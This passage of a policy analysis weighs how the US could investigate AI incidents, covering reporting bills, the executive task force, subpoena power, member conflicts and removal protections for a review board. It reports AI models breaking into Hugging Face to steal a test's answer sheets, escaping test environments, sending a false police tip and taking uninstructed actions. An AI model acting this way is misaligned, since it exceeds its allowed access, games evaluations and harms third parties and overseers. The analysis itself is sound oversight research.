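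| White House process | Federal officials | Immediately | No legal force |

The state laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met it. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold, according to GovAI.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, about a month before OpenAI disclosed that breach. Developers would have to report a model that tried to evade human oversight or bypass its safeguards, unauthorized access to a model's weights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. Moran calls the bill an early-warning mechanism and believes a separate reporting bill could pass more easily than a broad AI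 law. A larger draft from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, also includes a duty to report to Commerce.

Reporting therefore has support in both parties, and not all of its supporters oppose a board. Moran has not proposed his bill as a substitute for one. But Congress might well feel that it had dealt with the problem after passing a reporting law.

### Leaving it to the executive branch

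The White House is already building its own process. In October the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a senior defense official and one of the group's vice chairs, would design a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, but it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, listed "model control and accountability" among those risks.

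The following day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the visa applications would probably count. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. This definition is much better for learning from incidents than the one in the state laws, but companies don't have to use it.

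Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. The October warning came within days of Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor story reporting that on December 3, AI companies and the task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of the voluntary accord the companies signed in September. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and Congress will not have created a board by then. Federal agencies can also share classified information among themselves, and they already employ people who test models.

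But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A company that kept quiet would not break any task force rule, and a later president could drop the process. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give an executive agency a firmer legal basis by making DHS's emergency orders and developers' duty to report incidents legally binding. DHS would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before using its powers. According to a news story posted by Representative Ted Lieu's office, which relays POLITICO's reporting, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would generally cover models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop, and fines could reach $20 million a day.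 These powers are better suited to handling an emergency than to investigating it afterward, because a company has good reason to be guarded with an agency that can fine it that much. DHS might also have to judge its own handling of the emergency.

### What reporting leaves undone

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Moran's seven-day deadline would start when a developer discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the first two months, which were most of the delay. OpenAI's breach of the Australian portal happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. An investigator could ask why two leading companies each took so long to notice what their own models had done, and whether other developers have the same problem.

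Early reports are also bound to be incomplete. OpenAI apologized to Australia for waiting to finish its internal investigation instead of sharing preliminary findings sooner. Developers should report quickly, but some of what they say will then turn out to be wrong. Microsoft's mistaken explanation of how its key was stolen stayed online for six months. The federal practices call for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and analyze the root cause, but developers would still be investigating themselves, and none of them can see a competitor's records.

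Europe has gone further. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The report was useful mainly because the office could follow it up. But GovAI notes that EU law does not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

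Reporting also carries legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The administration seems aware of this problem. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company, so its account deserves some caution. Even if the account is accurate, the advice would not bind private plaintiffs.

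Aviation deals with this by keeping reporting separate from investigations. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, which the NTSB investigates.

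## Subpoena power and independence

The CSRB could not compel anyone to give it evidence, and the Homeland Security Secretary controlled its cases and membership. Anyone designing an AI board has to decide whether to change either arrangement. Congress discussed these questions in 2023 and 2024, when DHS asked it to give the CSRB its own statute.

### The 2023 proposal

In April 2023 Robert Silvers, the CSRB's chair, said that DHS wanted Congress to authorize the board's funding and give it subpoena power, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*.

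The bill DHS drafted treats a subpoena as a last resort. The chair would first ask for documents or testimony. If the response was inadequate, the chair could issue a subpoena with the approval of two-thirds of the federal members voting. Private members could recommend a subpoena but could not join the discussion or vote. The federal members would consider whether they could get the material some other way, how important it was, and whether a subpoena would affect a regulatory, criminal, intelligence or diplomatic effort. If a company still refused, the chair could ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

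The draft also gave companies a reason to cooperate before being subpoenaed. Anything they handed over voluntarily would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and keep its trade-secret protection. Litigants could not use the submission as evidence, and regulators could not base enforcement action on information they had only because of it. Subpoenaed material would get none of these guarantees, although the board could keep it confidential where the law allowed.

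Government bodies were exempt from subpoenas. If hackers broke into a federal agency, the board could have compelled the agency's contractors to testify but not the agency itself.

### What the witnesses said

Three outside experts testified about the board on January 17, 2024. Senator Maggie Hassan asked each of them what obstacles the board had faced without subpoena power and whether it needed that power. In their answers, which appear in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), none named a company that had refused to cooperate. None of them sat on the board, so they might not have known. Still, the case for subpoenas rested mainly on problems the board might face in the future.

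Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, said the CSRB in its current form "absolutely should not have subpoena power." She said its use could look anti-competitive if industry members were involved, or like an indirect way to regulate if officials were. But she wanted Congress to replace the board with an independent agency that had subpoena power and full-time investigators. During one of the incidents Wheeler had responded to, a lawyer told her to shut up. She said the real answers are often about three layers deeper than what companies were telling the board.

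John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, thought subpoena power was premature. CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and nobody yet knew what information those reports would leave out. He also worried that subpoenas would make CISA's relationship with companies more adversarial. Even if private members had no vote, a company might receive a subpoena from a board that included its competitors.

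Miller (2024) wrote in his testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, that the Log4j review was comparatively easy because few of the affected organizations were under investigation for their part in it. Some ITI members wanted to help but had difficulty reaching the board. This suggests that companies cooperate readily when nobody is blaming them, but it gives little reason to expect voluntary cooperation from a developer whose own mistakes are under review. Microsoft did cooperate in that position, but it is only one case.

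Trey Herr disagreed with Miller. He said that investigators routinely use subpoenas and that the board's would not be tied to any power to punish. He compared incident reports to the tabs on a folder and the board's work to the contents. In his written testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Herr (2024) praised the DHS draft for rewarding voluntary disclosure. He also wanted the board to have the power to get information from parts of the government that declined to cooperate, which the draft's exemption would have prevented.

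### Weights, logs and training records

Miller's argument for waiting is weaker for AI because no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that a model has escaped a test environment. An AI board would also have fewer sources of evidence. Many organizations could tell the CSRB about Log4j, but when a model escapes during a company's internal testing, that company may hold almost all the records.

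The most useful records are probably ordinary ones, such as the log of the model's actions, the network settings of the test machines and the messages staff sent when they noticed something wrong. The DHS draft would have allowed subpoenas for testimony and documents, including electronic ones, so a subpoena could have covered all of these.

Training records would help explain why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for a test of their hacking ability, according to Semafor. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI's training had rewarded the models for getting answers by any means. But a competitor could learn a great deal from the same records about how OpenAI builds its models, so the board would need strict rules about which of its members could see them.

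Weights are harder still, because although a file of weights is arguably an electronic document, it is of little use without the right software, enough computing power and a copy of the test environment. It would also be an attractive target for spies. The draft required the board to protect its files to at least the federal "moderate impact" standard, which is meant for systems whose compromise would do serious but not severe damage. This seems too low for the weights of a leading model.

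It would be safer for the developer to keep the weights and run the tests investigators request, with the investigators watching. The board would need explicit authority to order these tests, since a power to demand documents and testimony does not clearly include it. Federal law gives the NTSB similar authority to inspect and test aircraft and their parts after an accident.

A subpoena cannot recover logs that were never kept, as the Microsoft review showed. The draft would have let the board use an existing law that requires communications and cloud providers to preserve records on request, but it is doubtful whether that law covers an AI developer's internal tests. Requiring developers to preserve records as soon as they discover an incident would be more useful.

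The draft's protections also have an exception that would let prosecutors use information from a voluntary submission against anyone suspected of committing the cyber incident. This exception matters much more for AI. In an ordinary hack, the company talking to the board is usually the victim, but in the Hugging Face breach the intruders were OpenAI's own models. If Congress made developers criminally liable for such hacks, as Senator Hawley has suggested, a developer that spoke candidly to the board could be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. An AI version of the draft should narrow this exception, or companies will have much less reason to volunteer information.

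### Members who work for the industry

At the hearing, Herr said that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would be so disconnected from the systems it investigated that its work would be nearly meaningless. The 2023 DHS draft had kept private members and relied on recusal, requiring them to withdraw from any matter in which their employer had a financial interest.

That rule would exclude many people in AI. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. In a review of the Hugging Face breach, employees of OpenAI and Microsoft would have to step aside. On a strict reading, so would employees of rival developers, which could gain from a damaging report. Almost nobody at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) could take part in a joint review of the year's break-ins.

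The draft would shrink the pool further by requiring private members to serve without pay and hold a security clearance. Wheeler warned that requiring clearances would drastically limit the number of potential cybersecurity investigators. The problem is probably worse in AI, where many of the leading researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and cannot normally get a clearance. Independent evaluators are the obvious alternative, but there are few of them, and some also have conflicts of interest. METR, for example, has already investigated the Hugging Face breach, so its staff would be reviewing their own work.

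The witnesses suggested several ways to handle conflicts of interest. Herr proposed that half of the members be full-time and half part-time, under a full-time chair appointed by the president. Members could decide separately whether to recuse themselves from the vote to open a case, the investigation and the recommendations. At the hearing, he also suggested bringing in substitutes with similar expertise. Miller wanted companies to know in advance who would take part in a review and to be able to request a particular member's recusal. One ITI member suggested that a panel of officials choose the cases and a more diverse group analyze them.

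Full-time members and substitutes would help an AI board, but recusing members from only some stages of an investigation probably would not. A rival's employee has a conflict throughout, because the investigation exposes trade secrets and the recommendations may impose costs on a competitor. It would be better to let developers' engineers explain the evidence without giving them a vote on the findings, as the NTSB does under its party system.

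Full-time members can have industry ties as well. The Senate confirmed an American Airlines executive, John DeLeeuw, to the NTSB, as Fortune (2026) reported. For an AI board, Congress could require new members to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of cases involving a recent employer.

### Officials and the missing SolarWinds review

Government members have a different kind of conflict, because an official may hesitate to criticize his or her own agency. The draft's financial-interest rule applied only to private members. For federal members, the draft relied on general ethics law and on a system for managing conflicts that would be run by the Homeland Security Secretary, whose own department might be under review.

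The main reason to take subpoena power and independence seriously is that the CSRB never reviewed SolarWinds, the first case Biden's order gave it. Herr called this a shortcoming that "looms large" and offered two explanations that he described as speculative. A review might have cast an unwelcome light on the government's own cybersecurity, or the board might have been unable to do it properly without subpoenas.

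DHS's criteria for choosing cases suggest a more innocent explanation. Silvers said the department considered an incident's severity, whether a deep study would probably yield new lessons, whether others had already examined it closely and whether a review was in the national interest, according to Federal News Network. By the time the board began work in 2022, congressional committees, government auditors and security companies had all examined SolarWinds.

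This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Others had also studied Lapsus$, and Miller told the senators that the board's report on the group seemed to repeat a lot of existing advice. Herr also pointed out that the SolarWinds hackers had heavily exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's identity systems, the same kind of technology that featured in the Lapsus$ review and was likely to feature in the Microsoft one. A SolarWinds review might have drawn attention to that pattern earlier.

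Even a presidential order to review a particular incident did not produce a review, and the board had no duty to explain why. There is no proof that anyone avoided the case to protect the government. Herr wanted the board to publish its selection criteria and to be ready to tell Congress why it had passed over an important incident. Both steps would take little effort, and the board could still turn down weak cases.

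The DHS draft would also have let the board open a case by a two-thirds vote. A full board of 20 would have needed 14 votes, and ten of its members would have been private, so at least four officials would have had to agree.

An AI board would face the same difficulty if its members came from agencies that test models. If the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing center had examined a model before it caused harm, their officials on the board would have to ask what their own tests had missed. Herr thought the CSRB should eventually leave DHS, as the NTSB left the Department of Transportation.

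### Whether a statute protects a board

In January 2025, the government dismissed every member of the CSRB with one memo. The NTSB is a good test of whether a statute would have prevented this, because its statute allows the president to remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

On May 5, 2025, a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, to say that his position was terminated immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown, a Democrat, sued. The White House said Trump had acted well within his legal rights (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 Trump had also fired a Republican member, Todd Inman.

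While Brown's case was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who use it. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

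The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the court did not fully define executive power but gave examples: issuing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court. In a separate case the same day, the court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's distinct history.

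Brown seemed to have a better argument than an FTC commissioner because the NTSB does not regulate airlines, but on October 31 Judge Dabney Friedrich held that NTSB members also wield executive power and that Congress could not protect them from removal. She also dismissed Brown's discrimination claim and a second suit in which he had tried to win his seat back from DeLeeuw. Brown's term was due to end on December 31, 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), so most of it had passed during the litigation.

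A higher court could still disagree with Friedrich, but for now the members of an AI board modeled on the NTSB should expect that a president can fire them. Subpoena power may strengthen the president's legal case for doing so, because compelling private companies to hand over evidence looks more like executive power than asking them for it does. A purely advisory board might have a stronger claim to protection from removal, but the Supreme Court has not settled that question.

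Staff may be better protected from removal than board members. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) reported in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that a district judge in July upheld removal protections for "inferior officers," who work under more senior appointees. Congress could try to give an AI board's chief investigator similar protection, although *Slaughter* left the issue open.

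Another option is to require a quorum, the minimum number of members a board needs to act. This gives the Senate some influence, because it can refuse to confirm the members needed to reach that number. But a president can stop a board from acting by firing enough of its members. The NTSB needs three of its five members for a quorum, and after Inman's dismissal its website listed exactly three, with DeLeeuw about to join them.

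A statute is still worth having. After both dismissals, the NTSB kept its career staff and legal powers, and Fortune reported that it was investigating more than 1,000 cases. The CSRB had only about five full-time employees, and its Salt Typhoon review stopped when its members left. If Congress had passed the 2023 draft, the secretary could probably still have dismissed the members, because the draft did not restrict removal. But the department would have been legally required to maintain a board and a permanent staff for it.

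### The Hugging Face breach under three arrangements

The table compares the options using the Hugging Face breach as an example. The CSRB-style board works under Biden's 2021 order, with changes from the DHS draft noted where they matter. The entries for Markey's board draw on Johnson's account of the bill, and those marked "probably" assume that it would work like the NTSB.

| | CSRB-style board | Markey's board | Company-led inquiry |
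| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could open the case | The president or the Homeland Security Secretary; under the draft, also two-thirds of the board | Probably the board itself | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Within scope? | Yes, if officials judged the breach significant | Uncertain, because Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure | Yes, as far as the companies chose |
| Evidence it could compel | None; under the draft, documents and testimony from companies | Testimony, and probably records | None from outsiders |
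| Who must recuse | Employees of OpenAI, Hugging Face and their investors, and probably of rivals | Members and staff with a financial interest in the outcome | Nobody |
| What would be published | A report with confidential material removed | Probably a full report on causes and remedies | Whatever the companies chose |
| Who could stop it | The secretary or the president | Probably the president, by firing members; Congress, by cutting funds | OpenAI, for the most part |

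The company-led inquiry is faster, and OpenAI's engineers know the systems best. But even an outside investigator such as METR would work within limits that the companies set. In the September letter that ARI posted, the advocacy groups complained that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

A CSRB-style board could probably start within weeks if the secretary appointed members, and it could ask other developers the same questions. But it would depend on OpenAI's goodwill for nearly all the important evidence, and the FTC's investigation might make the company cautious. The draft's subpoena power and protections would improve the board's position considerably, though the secretary would still receive the report first and could release only parts of it.

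Markey's board would probably get the most evidence if it had jurisdiction. Courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena only if the investigation is within the agency's authority, so OpenAI could use the uncertainty about scope to delay the case for months. The board's supply-chain reviews might cover the incident, because many developers rely on models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts. It would be simpler for Congress to amend the bill to cover any serious break-in by an AI agent, whoever the victim is.
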